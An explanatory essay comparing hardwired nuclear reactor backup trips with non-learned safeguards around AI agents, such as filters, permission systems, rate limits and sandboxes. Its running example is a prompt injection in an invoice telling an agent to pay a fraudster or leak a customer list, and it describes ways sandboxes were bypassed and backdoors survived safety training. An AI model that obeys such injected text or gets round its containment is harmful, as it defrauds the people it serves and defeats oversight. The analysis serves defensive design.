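# Non-learned safeguards for AI systems compared with the hardwired backups of nuclear reactors

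## Reactor backups and the safeguards around AI systems

A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors the reactor and shuts it down or cools it when a measurement passes a set limit. In many plants, computers now do part of this. A software fault could disable every copy of the program at once, so some plants, such as Sizewell B in England, keep a second, simpler system that runs no software. AI developers have a similar problem. Their main safeguards against harmful behaviour come from training, and they add simpler barriers around these, built from fixed rules, ordinary code or hardware. Whether such a barrier does for an AI system what the hardwired backup does for a reactor depends on the details of both.

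### From sensor to falling rods

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes one common arrangement in a training manual, the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. For example, four separate channels, each with its own sensor and power supply, measure the pressure in the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water from boiling. In each channel, an electronic switch compares the reading with a setpoint of 2,385 pounds per square inch. If the reading is above the setpoint, the switch's output voltage drops to zero, which opens a contact in each of two logic circuits. When at least two of the four channels read above the setpoint, the logic circuits cut the current to coils in the reactor's trip breakers. The breakers open, the mechanisms that hold up the control rods lose power, and the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

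In engineering, a trip is an automatic action that takes a system out of operation and into a safe state. A demand is an occasion that calls for a safeguard to act. A reactor's protection system is designed to go into a safe, or at least acceptable, state if it loses input power, which is its most likely fault.

The four channels and two logic circuits are there for redundancy, meaning extra copies that let the system work when one part has broken. The arithmetic is attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each channel misses a high pressure on one demand in a hundred, and that the channels break independently of each other. The two-out-of-four logic then fails only if at least three channels miss the same event:

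4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

If the four channels fail independently, the system fails on about four demands in a million. A shared fault that disables all four on one demand in a thousand raises the chance of failure to about one in a thousand, some 250 times higher. Adding a fifth or sixth copy of the same channel would hardly reduce it. The failure of several safeguards for one shared reason is called a common-cause failure (many nuclear documents call it a common-mode failure).

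Twice in four days in February 1983, both trip breakers at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey stayed closed after receiving a signal to open, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. On the second occasion, 25 seconds passed before the manual trip shut it down, as the plant reported to the NRC (1983). According to the NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*, the cause was excessive wear, after improper maintenance, in the relays that open the breakers. The second breaker provided no backup because the same poor maintenance had affected both.

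Estimates for the wider fleet support the same conclusion. The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* reviewed about 15,000 events from 1984 to 1995 and estimated the system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when called on, at 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 45,000. Common-cause failures made up about 95% of that estimate, and a single type of circuit card, one in each logic circuit, accounted for nearly half of it. The study found few serious common-cause events in those years, so the 95% comes largely from its model. Including manual trips by the operator lowered the estimated failure probability by about three quarters, mainly because the manual signal bypasses those cards. Adding a third identical card would presumably have lowered it much less.

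### Why software sharpened the worry

Software made shared failure a more pressing concern, as Preckshot explained in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NRC document NUREG/CR-6303, 1994). Preckshot wrote that in older analogue systems, engineers could usually assume that any common-mode failure would come from slow processes such as corrosion or premature wear. Because parts wear at different rates, a technician may find one stiff relay before the others stick, although nobody did at Salem. A programming error gives no such warning, because computers that run the same program on nearly the same readings will reach the faulty instruction at nearly the same moment.

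The Turkey Point plant in Florida had an error of this kind for about three years. Its two reactors shared four load sequencers, programmable controllers that start emergency pumps in the right order after an accident but do not trip the reactor. In November 1994, one sequencer failed to start a pump during a test. According to the NRC's event report, *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995), engineers traced the fault to the sequencer's self-testing routine, which was meant to make the equipment more dependable. During five of the routine's test steps, the sequencer could fail to respond to a real emergency signal if the plant still had outside power. All four sequencers had the same defect, and with automatic self-testing switched on, each was unreliable for about five hours in every sixteen. Both the designer and the independent verifier had missed the defect.

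Nuclear engineers guard against such faults with defence in depth, which Preckshot describes as concentric barriers that must all fail before radiation or dangerous energy can harm anyone. The classic example is the fuel's metal cladding, the pressure vessel and the containment building. The same principle applies to the instruments. If the ordinary control system fails, the trip system stops the reactor. If that fails too, emergency equipment cools the fuel while operators find another way to shut down the reactor. But layers only help if one cause cannot defeat several of them. In 1993 the NRC therefore approved a rule for computerised designs. Where a postulated common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of performing that function, or a different function that serves instead, and document why it is unlikely to suffer the same failure.

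Preckshot meant the analysis to apply to computers and also to any "new-technology safety systems whose reliability properties are imperfectly known". That description fits well with the safeguards that AI developers now rely on.

### Agents and their learned safeguards

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a payment system or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). An agent that pays a company's invoices, for example, might read incoming documents, compare them with the company's orders and send the money. A fraudster could submit an invoice that contains, in white letters on a white page, an instruction to pay into a different account. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system will follow them. Language models are vulnerable to it because the owner's instructions and the stranger's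 document both reach the model as text. *Parallax* (2026), a paper on the security of agents, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

Most of the protection against this and other misbehaviour is learned, meaning that training determines how it behaves. Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and training pushes it towards what they preferred; in a variant, another AI model does the rating, guided by written principles. Developers also use classifiers, which are models that sort inputs or outputs into harmful and harmless, and monitoring models that read what an agent does and raise an alarm. Finally, developers write safety rules into the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives with each task. These rules count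 as learned safeguards even though their text is fixed, because the model follows them only as a result of training. *Parallax* treats such rules as the dominant approach to agent safety, and a weak one, partly because long conversations can weaken their effect.

Several of these could fail on the same demand. They often read the same text, and a passage that misleads one may mislead another. They may also come from similar data, similar training methods or even the same starting model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven techniques for aligning a model with human aims and asked which of seven conditions would make each one fail. The conditions included a model that only pretends to share its trainers' aims, and tasks on which judging an answer is no easier than producing it. The two kinds of feedback training above and a method in which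 a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, all easy to apply, shared almost all their weaknesses. All three depend on the same sequence of training steps.

A calculation in the same paper shows how much this matters. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail together one time in ten. Real safeguards lie somewhere between those extremes, but Dung and Mai did not measure where. Their analysis is theoretical and, by their own account, exploratory, and it leaves out classifiers and monitors. They do cite one experiment, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, in which three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a planted habit of misbehaving whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They also found two learned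 techniques with largely different weaknesses: debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly. Learned safeguards therefore do not necessarily all fail together, but there is some reason to expect that the ones in common use will.

### Barriers that do not learn

A non-learned safeguard, or barrier, gets its behaviour from written rules, ordinary code or hardware. Five kinds are relevant here, and the invoice agent could have all of them.

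- A rule-based filter checks text against fixed patterns, and might reject any outgoing message that contains something in the format of a password or a card number.
- A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent's programs can run without reaching the rest of the machine or the network.
- A permission system lists the files, accounts and operations that the agent may use, and blocks everything else or refers it to a person.
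- A rate limit caps what the agent can do in a given time, say twenty payments or £5,000 a day.
- A hardware control puts the limit into physical equipment, such as a network link that carries data in one direction only or a switch that cuts the power.

Text that an AI system reads, such as a sentence in an invoice, cannot change a rate limit. This makes non-learned safeguards attractive, much as a hardwired reactor trip is attractive because it has no software that could fail.

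### Earlier comparisons with nuclear safety

The general idea of layered safeguards has wide support in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence, but warned that they were unlikely to be enough on their own. Fewer people have looked closely at what AI safety can learn from reactors.

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), an early comparison written when GPT-4 was a leading model, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues took three principles from nuclear practice: independence, diversity and redundancy. They illustrated independence with the Fukushima disaster, where one tsunami knocked out external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries. They also gave reasons not to copy reactors directly. Operators can return a reactor to a safe state by shutting it down. Reactors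 come in a few well-known designs and their accidents follow a few patterns, while AI systems and their failures vary far more. Because AI systems are software rather than hardware, it is also harder to estimate the probability that a safeguard will fail. They preferred cybersecurity as a model, partly because its practitioners also face opponents who search for weak points.

Most of these differences are real, and the presence of an opponent may be the most serious, because a fraudster, unlike a burst pipe, can choose the demand placed on a safeguard. The contrast between hardware and software is weaker than it looks. Reactor protection systems already used software by the time of Preckshot's analysis, and the hardwired backup exists because of that software. In this respect, reactors resemble AI systems more than Ee and colleagues allowed.

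The usual way to calculate risk is to list every possible accident, multiply each one's frequency by its consequences, and add up the results. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argued that nobody can complete this list for systems that run on large language models, especially when opponents adapt. They recommended more than a hundred strategies from nuclear and other engineering that do not require probabilities. Two of their examples closely resemble a reactor's backup. One is to use several filters of different kinds on a model's inputs and outputs, and the other is software that hands over to a human when something unusual happens. They did not examine when filters of different kinds would fail together.

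Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and sorted them into four areas: the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The design of protection systems is not one of these areas. Differences between the two technologies that recur in these works include the intangible nature of software, the speed of AI progress and the leading role of private companies. Hatz thinks a comparison can be useful because it fails, if the point where it fails is informative. Earlier, the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) cautioned that simple comparisons with other industries on common-mode software failure can mislead, because those industries assure safety differently.

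### Two questions for any barrier

One test from the NRC's 1993 rule also applies to AI systems. A barrier should be different enough from the learned safeguard that a single cause is unlikely to defeat both. A separate barrier can still fail this test. In one filing with the NRC, a plant's operator described a trip on reactor water level that was independent of the main protection system but not diverse enough to count in the analysis, because it ran on a programmable controller. A barrier around an AI system could fall short in the same way, for example if the agent can rewrite the file that holds its permissions.

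The other question is whether the barrier can detect the danger at all. This hardly arises in the pressure example, because a pressure sensor measures the dangerous pressure itself. If the hidden text in the invoice names a new bank account, a list of approved accounts will stop the payment. But if the text instead leads the agent to accept an inflated bill from a genuine supplier, for an amount below the daily limit, all five barriers would let the payment through even if they were working perfectly, because the account is on the list, the format is correct and the sum is allowed.

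## What makes a reactor backup diverse

An engineer who argues that one cause is unlikely to defeat two systems has to say how the systems differ. Preckshot's 1994 guide to analysing protection systems lists six kinds of difference. The three that matter most for backups are design, functional and signal diversity, and a plant can easily have one without the others.

### Design, function and signal

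Design diversity is the use of different approaches to solve the same or a similar problem. For example, one system might use a magnetic circuit to decide when the pressure is too high, while another uses a computer program. Engineers hope the two will fail in different ways, although Preckshot warned that different designs may still share parts or ideas.

Two systems have functional diversity if they help keep the reactor safe in physically different ways. For example, one might drop control rods into the core while the other injects boron, a "poison" that absorbs neutrons as the rods do.

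Signal diversity means detecting a problem from different measured quantities, so that one can reveal it even if the instruments misread the others. In a boiling-water reactor, a pressure surge squeezes the steam bubbles in the core, which increases the number of neutrons. A trip that responds to neutrons can therefore catch a surge that the pressure sensors have missed.

Within each kind, Preckshot ranked the possible differences by how much they help.

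| | Helps most | Helps less | Helps least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different approaches within one technology, such as circuits using alternating and direct current | Different arrangement and connection of parts |
| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as rods and boron | Different purpose, control logic or means of actuation | Different response times, such as a second system that acts only if the accident persists |
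| Signal | Different quantities sensed through different physical effects, such as pressure and neutrons | Different quantities sensed through the same effect, such as pressure and a water level inferred from pressure | The same quantity, sensed by a second set of similar sensors |

The rankings are qualitative and rest on engineering judgement. With signals, for instance, if a plant infers its water level from a pressure difference, whatever upsets the pressure sensors may upset both the pressure and water-level readings.

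The remaining three kinds are equipment, human and software diversity, and Preckshot had doubts about all of them. Two suppliers may buy the same circuit board from one manufacturer and sell it under their own labels. A company that is new to nuclear work would differ from the original supplier, but it might make basic errors that an experienced one would avoid. Programmers working from the same requirements seem to make similar mistakes too often, although Preckshot called the data, from a 1986 paper by Knight and Leveson, very sparse. Writing the second program in another language adds little diversity, because modern languages have so much in common.

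A non-digital system has a large advantage as a backup to a digital one. Preckshot thought that engineers could easily accept the two as diverse, while showing that two digital systems are diverse takes a longer argument. For example, if one developer builds both digital systems on similar equipment, they would probably need different programs and either different functions or different signals.

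### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, Britain's only pressurised-water reactor, began commercial service in 1995 with two protection systems. The NRC's 2010 study *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* describes both. Each system has four channels and acts when two of them agree. The primary system runs programs on Intel microprocessors and handles the full range of accidents considered in the plant's design. In the secondary system, analogue trip units process the sensor signals, and modules called Laddics do the voting by sending pulses of current through magnetic cores.

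The secondary system was a condition of the plant's licence. When Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate reviewed the design, the nuclear industry had begun to worry about shared software faults and had very little experience with computerised protection. After a special risk-based review, the Inspectorate required a backup for the more frequent events, built with thoroughly different technology to reduce the risk from a mistake in the primary system's requirements or software. Laddics suited this well because they had a long, well-documented record in Britain's older gas-cooled reactors.

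The two systems differ in more than their logic. Westinghouse supplied the primary one, while British Energy and GEC, a British engineering company, developed the secondary one. They use separate sensors and trip breakers from different vendors. No communication link connects the two systems. The secondary system can also cut power to the rod control equipment, which gives it another way to drop the rods.

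If the Laddic logic loses power, it goes into a known safe state. The primary system needs timers and self-diagnostic programs to find faults and force it into a known state. How well this works depends on whether the diagnostics are complete and free of faults themselves, and at Turkey Point the fault was in the self-testing routine.

The safety case, the documented argument on which the licence rests, relies on the backup only for events that engineers expect more often than once in a thousand years. A backup adds less protection against rarer events because they seldom coincide with a failure of the primary system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident happens once in ten thousand years and the primary system fails on one demand in a thousand. The two would coincide about once in ten million years, even without a backup. An event that happens every year would coincide with the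 same failure about once in a thousand years.

### "Hardwired" and "functionally diverse" are different claims

Sizewell's secondary system is hardwired, but it is not functionally diverse in the strongest sense. Both systems trip the reactor by letting the control rods fall, so neither would work if the rods jammed. The separate breakers and the cut to the rod control power count as different means of actuation, a kind of diversity that Preckshot ranked second.

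"Hardwired" describes how a system reaches its decision, while "functionally diverse" describes what it does to the reactor or which physical relationship it uses to detect trouble. Hardwiring protects against programming errors, but much less against errors in the requirements. If analysts set the pressure limit too high and give it to both the team programming the main system and the team wiring the backup, both will build in the same mistake. A trip that uses a different quantity or mechanism is more likely to avoid the error.

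Much of the functional diversity at Sizewell B is inside the computerised system. Each of its four channels contains separate subsystems with their own processors. For any accident, the subsystems monitor different quantities, using different types of sensor. Engineers used this kind of diversity in reactors long before they worried about software.

The Darlington plant in Canada has almost the opposite arrangement. Its first two units, which entered service in 1990, have two digital shutdown systems. The first drops solid rods into the reactor, and the second injects a neutron-absorbing liquid under pressure into the moderator, the water that slows the neutrons. Either system can shut down the reactor in less than two seconds and respond to every accident considered in the design, so neither is really a backup to the other.

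Because both systems run software, the designers made the software as different as they reasonably could. The first system uses General Automation computers programmed in FORTRAN and assembler. The second uses Digital Equipment Corporation computers programmed in Pascal and a different assembler. Separate teams within one company, Atomic Energy of Canada, developed the two systems with different tools. Where feasible, each system also monitors two different quantities for each accident, but these quantities differ between the systems in only a few cases.

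Which plant is better protected depends on the fault. Jammed rods would defeat both trips at Sizewell B but only one at Darlington. A misunderstanding about how software should handle an unusual reading could affect both of Darlington's systems, but it could hardly affect Sizewell B's Laddics.

The owners of Temelín, a nuclear plant in the Czech Republic, replaced its original Russian instrumentation with a Westinghouse design modelled on Sizewell B, and the first unit entered service in 2002. As at Sizewell B, the secondary system covers only events expected more than once in a thousand years and has its own sensors and breakers. Unlike Sizewell B's, it runs on microprocessors. The primary system uses Intel chips and programs written mainly in PL/M-86, while the secondary uses Motorola chips and programs written in Ada. Separate divisions of Westinghouse supplied them. The plant has to cope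 with an accident during a common-cause failure of either system, but not with both systems failing at once.

### Scoring the differences

Preckshot's method helped engineers find where a plant needed more diversity, but it did not establish how much was enough. Applicants found it hard to use. According to the NRC, they typically concluded that human diversity, meaning different people or companies, was the only kind they could claim without much regulatory uncertainty. But Preckshot considered human diversity the hardest kind to assess.

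The 2010 study was an attempt to answer the question. It revised Preckshot's six attributes into seven, which together contain 25 criteria. Design, functional and signal diversity did not change. Equipment diversity became two attributes, one for the manufacturer and one for the hardware that processes the logic. Human diversity became "life-cycle" diversity, to make clear that it concerned the people who develop and maintain a system, not the plant's operators. Software diversity became "logic" diversity, so that it could also describe systems without software.

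The study then grouped designs into three strategies according to their technology.

- Strategy A pairs fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital. Sizewell B is the main example.
- Strategy B pairs different approaches within digital technology, such as a microprocessor that runs a program and a chip whose circuits engineers have configured for one task.
- Strategy C pairs different versions of the same approach, such as two microprocessors with different internal designs. Darlington and Temelín both fit this description.

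All three strategies also include deliberate functional and signal diversity, and use different manufacturers or at least separate teams. The NRC considered a fourth strategy, in which both systems use the same platform, but did not develop it. Dukovany, another Czech plant, comes close to this fourth strategy. Its two lines of protection run on identical platforms but monitor different quantities and open different breakers. The argument for such a design is that different inputs are unlikely to trigger the same hidden fault at once. The NRC accepted that this reduces the risk, but pointed out that the platform could still fail in some untested condition that affects both lines.

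An appendix to the study turns all this into a score. Each criterion first receives a weight based on Preckshot's ranking. If an attribute has N criteria, the criterion ranked r has the weight

(N − r + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + N)

The weights are therefore 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167 for an attribute with three criteria, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for an attribute with four.

Each attribute also has its own weight, based on how often engineers have used it. The NRC took 15 examples from foreign reactors, other industries, and research or regulatory positions, and counted the criteria that each one met. It left out spacecraft and aircraft, partly because limits on size and mass restrict their designers' choices. The 15 examples met the three criteria for signal diversity 39 times out of a possible 45, which gives that attribute a weight of 0.867.

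To score a design, an engineer adds up the weights of the criteria it meets within each attribute, multiplies each sum by the attribute's weight, and adds the seven results. The engineer then divides the total by 2.71, the average for the 15 examples. The NRC proposed accepting designs that score at least 1.0, meaning they are at least as diverse as the average example.

In the appendix's worked example, a reactor with a microprocessor-based protection system scores only 0.56, although it already uses different mechanisms and signals. An analogue backup from another manufacturer scores 1.28. About 0.90 of that comes from the analogue technology and the other differences the method automatically credits with it. A backup with every possible functional and signal difference, but no others, would score only 0.54. The method therefore gives more credit to hardwired backups than to functionally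 diverse ones.

The study records which criteria each plant met, so the same weights can be applied to the three plants above. The figures are rounded.

| Attribute (weight) | Sizewell B | Darlington | Temelín |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (1.000) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Equipment manufacturer (0.250) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Logic-processing equipment (0.644) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Functional (0.600) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
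| Life-cycle (0.683) | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Logic (0.733) | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Signal (0.867) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Score (sum divided by 2.71) | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The order seems reasonable, but the scores are not reliable to two decimal places. Because the NRC set the threshold by averaging a group of designs, some of those designs, including Temelín, fall below it. Sizewell B's functional score includes 0.30 for a "different underlying mechanism", which the NRC credited because magnetic cores process logic differently from microprocessors. That is a difference in design, and the method already counts it under design. Without the duplicate credit, Sizewell B would score 1.29.

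The attribute weights have a more basic problem, because they use popularity as evidence of effectiveness. Engineers may choose a kind of diversity because it is cheap or customary. The low weight for equipment manufacturer is also partly an accident of the formula, which assumes that one design could meet all four of that attribute's criteria, even though two systems cannot have both the same manufacturer and different ones. The 15 examples met an average of one criterion each for manufacturer and one for design, yet design received a weight of 1.000 and manufacturer only 0.250. Above all, the calculation uses no data on whether diverse systems fail together less often. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) states that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the sole basis for accepting a design.

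### Diversity without independence

Diversity adds to independence but cannot replace it, so a high diversity score would mean little if the two systems depended on each other. Preckshot wrote that analysts should assume diverse systems will fail together if they are not independent.

When two quite different programs run on the same computer, a designer may argue that the operating system keeps them apart. Preckshot considered this argument hard to defend because it depends on the operating system having no faults. Separate computers are better, but they can still disrupt each other through a network, for instance if one sends data that the other cannot handle or fails to send data that the other is waiting for. Preckshot's conditions for containing such faults include no shared memory, one-way communication, and checks on all incoming data.

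Even well-separated protection systems often control the same valves and pumps, so their commands have to be combined at some point. At Sizewell B, some valves can receive commands from both protection systems and from the ordinary control system. If the commands conflict, relay-based devices give priority to the one that leads to a safe state. Temelín needed a more complicated arrangement because each of its protection systems must be able to compensate for the loss of the other. Signals from both pass through a common priority module, which could in principle disable both. Westinghouse therefore built it from simple, non-programmable logic that engineers could test more fully than software.

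Other connections are easier to miss. The NRC warned in 2010 that manufacturers were putting small embedded computers into sensors and power supplies, so an apparently analogue system might contain software. Under the NRC's 2024 guidance, diverse parts of a digital system should also not share an engineering or maintenance tool if its failure could affect both.

Independence was also at issue in the British version of the EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor designed in France and Germany. In 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that its control and safety systems were too closely interconnected. The British regulator also questioned whether the designers, EDF and Areva, could justify the reliability they claimed for the two computer platforms that ran these systems. The designers agreed to add a non-computerised safety system to protect the reactor if both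 platforms failed. The reasoning is similar to that at Sizewell B, in that when doubts about software limit confidence, more software does little to remove them. A set of common positions by European regulators, which the NRC cited in its 2010 study, had already recommended non-computerised technology as a source of diversity.

### What American regulators accept

American policy is more flexible. In May 2023, the NRC's commissioners revised the 1993 rule that required a diverse means. Under the new policy, an applicant has to show that the failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is not significant to risk. The NRC's 2024 guidance describes several ways to do this:

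- The digital system can contain diverse parts, each able to perform the safety function without relying on components that they share.
- Testing can show that the system has no hidden design defects.
- The applicant can justify some other technique, such as a timer that does not depend on the system's software and moves equipment to a safe state.
- An existing system, a new one or the plant's operators can provide a backup. Operators count only if an evaluation shows that their actions would be feasible and reliable in the time available.
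- Analysis can show that the consequences would be acceptable. For the more frequent events, one condition is that any release of radiation stays within 10% of the dose guideline.
- For less important equipment, a simpler assessment can show that the failure is sufficiently unlikely.

If a failure is significant to risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate, the applicant must still provide a diverse means, but it does not have to be hardwired. Preckshot had already described diverse digital systems as acceptable, and the 2024 guidance does not require even the control room's independent manual controls to be hardwired.

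The testing option is narrow, because the tests have to cover every possible combination of inputs, every possible sequence of those combinations, and every path the logic can take. A device with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 combinations, which a machine could try in moments, but about a trillion possible sequences of four combinations. A designer could meet the requirement for a very simple device, especially one with no memory of earlier inputs, but not for a typical computerised protection system. The simplicity of many hardwired backups is therefore an advantage separate from their diversity, because it makes them easier to check, whatever system they back up.

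The NRC also asks its reviewers to consider what happens if a common-cause failure makes a digital system act when it should not. This can be worse than a failure to act. For example, if only part of an emergency cooling system starts but the instruments show that all of it has, operators may take longer to find and correct the problem than if nothing had started.

### When the sensors misread the accident

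In the cases so far, the instruments have given a fairly accurate picture of the reactor, and the danger has been that the equipment behind them would not respond. Preckshot distinguished three types of failure, and only two of them fit that description. In a Type 1 failure, a fault in the instrumentation both causes the trouble and blocks the response, which could happen if the control and protection systems share a sensor. In a Type 2 failure, the protection system has already failed unnoticed when an accident happens. The defect at Turkey Point could have led to a Type 2 failure.

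In a Type 3 failure, the sensors that should detect the accident give misleading readings. The accident may have changed how the instruments respond, or an unforeseen sequence of events may have made the measured quantities behave differently than the designers expected. For example, some gauges measure water level by converting pressure to height using an assumed water density. If steam bubbles form, the density falls and the reading no longer matches the true level.

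Design diversity does not help if the backup relies on the same misleading reading. A Laddic backup will compare that reading correctly with the setpoint and do nothing. A system that injects poison instead of dropping rods will also do nothing if it is triggered by the same signal. More sensors of the same kind would probably give the same misleading reading, so the voting logic would not reveal the problem either.

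Preckshot's remedy for Type 3 failures was signal diversity. These failures are unpredictable by definition, so designers cannot prepare for each one. They can only make sure that a serious accident would also show up in another measured quantity, ideally one that relies on a different physical effect. This is why the subsystems at Sizewell B monitor more than one quantity for each accident, as Darlington's shutdown systems do where possible.

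The inflated bill from the genuine supplier is a similar case, because none of the invoice agent's barriers checks whether the price is right. A second spending limit would also let this payment through, even if it were built into separate hardware. Comparing the bill with the price on the original order might stop the payment.

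## Sandboxes and permission systems

A hardwired trip is trustworthy partly because engineers can check almost everything it might do. Computer security adopted a similar ideal in the 1970s, and the sandboxes and permission systems around AI agents meet it to varying degrees. Suppose the invoice agent receives a fraudster's invoice with three hidden instructions: upload the company's customer list to a website, pay into a new bank account, and treat the total as £4,900 instead of £490. With these safeguards, the upload is fairly easy to stop and the false total is the hardest.

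### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view of what this would require. The panel worried most about a malicious user who was authorized to use the system and could write programs for it, whom guards and locked doors would not stop. An AI agent that has just read an invoice containing malicious instructions is in much the same position, since it already has access to the company's systems and can often write and run programs.

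The panel proposed a reference monitor, a checker that stands between programs and everything they might use. It compares each request with a table of permissions. For a small company, the table might look like this:

| | Inbox | Supplier accounts | Customer list | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Read | Read | No access | Request payments |
| Accounts clerk | Read, write | Read, write | Read | Request payments |

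Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that checks requests. It must be tamper-proof, and every request must go through it. It must also be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody could be sure that it met the first two requirements.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so some requests went unchecked. The operating system itself was unsuitable as the monitor. With its supporting software, it had 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

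Anderson did not think break-in tests could show a system to be secure. Friendly attackers can find flaws, but the system's security is still unknown if they fail to get in. The NRC's strict conditions for accepting tests of reactor software reflect a similar view.

A reference monitor checks who is making a request and what action they are requesting, but not why. Under the rules in the table above, a payment request from the invoice agent gets the same result whether the clerk or the fraudster prompted it.

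### Least privilege and deny by default

Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing such protection. Universities still teach them, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduced the original page for a computer security class.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. The invoice agent does not need the customer list, so the company should not give it access. The hidden instruction to upload the list then fails, even if the agent tries to follow it.

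Another principle, now usually called deny by default, is to list what is allowed and refuse everything else. If the company blocks payments only to a list of known fraudulent accounts and someone forgets to add one, the fraudster gets paid and nobody may notice. If it instead pays only accounts on an approved list, the same mistake leaves a genuine supplier unpaid, and the supplier complains. Mistakes in the approved list tend to be safer and easier to discover. Much the same reasoning is behind the design of the reactor channels that signal a trip when they lose power.

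Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access, and were wary of designs that save effort by reusing the results of earlier checks. If the company removes a supplier from its approved list at noon, a payment program that still uses the morning's copy will keep paying that supplier.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox applies these ideas to whole programs. The common kinds differ mainly in how much software must be free of exploitable faults for the sandbox to contain the program.

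In a process sandbox, the agent's program runs on the computer alongside other programs. Whenever it tries to open a file, start another program or connect to the network, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, checks the request against the sandbox's rules. The kernel must therefore be sound, but modern kernels contain millions of lines of code, so by Anderson's standard they are far too large to verify.

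A container also gives the program its own view of the files, running programs and network, so most of the computer is not visible from inside. An ordinary container still relies on the host computer's kernel, and a serious flaw there can let the program escape. Some designs add another layer, such as gVisor, a smaller kernel that handles most of the program's requests itself and makes only a restricted set of requests to the host's kernel. An attacker would normally have to defeat gVisor before reaching the host.

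A virtual machine is a simulated computer, called the guest, with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor controls which parts of the real computer's memory and devices the guest can use. An agent that takes over the guest's kernel is still confined to the virtual machine, as long as the hypervisor and the hardware are sound. A guest can request far fewer operations from a hypervisor than a program can from a kernel, which leaves fewer places for errors. Anderson's panel had already suggested putting a small security kernel underneath virtual machines.

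This order of strength holds when each kind is set up sensibly. A virtual machine that shares the host's entire disk would protect the customer list less well than a process sandbox that hides the list.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products (*How we contain Claude across products*, May 2026).

On its chat website, claude.ai, Anthropic runs the model's code in a gVisor container on its own servers. The files last only for the session, and the code cannot reach the user's computer. This design limits the damage most, but also limits what the agent can do. An invoice agent built this way could read an uploaded invoice but not search the company's files.

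Claude Code, a programming agent, works on the user's machine. Anthropic added a process sandbox that lets programs read files, write only within the project's folder, and use the network only with permission. The network rule would block the instruction to upload the customer list, although the agent might well be able to read the list. The sandbox also cut Claude Code's permission requests to the user by 84%.

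However, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can get a command run outside the sandbox. That breaks Anderson's requirement that every request go through the check. Three vulnerabilities reported between mid-2025 and January 2026 broke it in another way. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a command from a downloaded project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The fix delayed reading such files until the user had answered.

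Claude Cowork is for office workers, who are less likely to understand the commands an agent would run. Anthropic therefore put the first version in a full virtual machine. The only parts of the user's computer it could access were the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder. Passwords and other credentials stayed in the host's secure store. Unlike Claude Code, this version had no outside process that could grant exceptions.

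Six main controls isolate the virtual machine, or guest. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working if the agent gained root access, meaning full control of the guest. The other four depend on the guest, so an agent with root access could presumably disable them. Anthropic kept those four simple because the outer layers provide most of the protection. It says the hypervisor boundary and vsock, a communication channel between guest and host, protect the user's folder.

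If the invoice agent took over the guest, it could still damage the invoices in the shared folder, but it could not open a customer list stored elsewhere on the computer. Folder permissions can reduce that damage, because Cowork can share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but no deletions.

Anthropic later moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, because Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The code the agent writes still runs inside. Anthropic also moved out the local connectors, which link the agent to other software, and treats them like any other program the user installs. It thought moving the main program had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls the files and network available to the agent's code. Moving the connectors may matter more for an invoice agent, because if it pays through a connector on the host,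 the request to pay the fraudster's account never passes through the virtual machine's controls.

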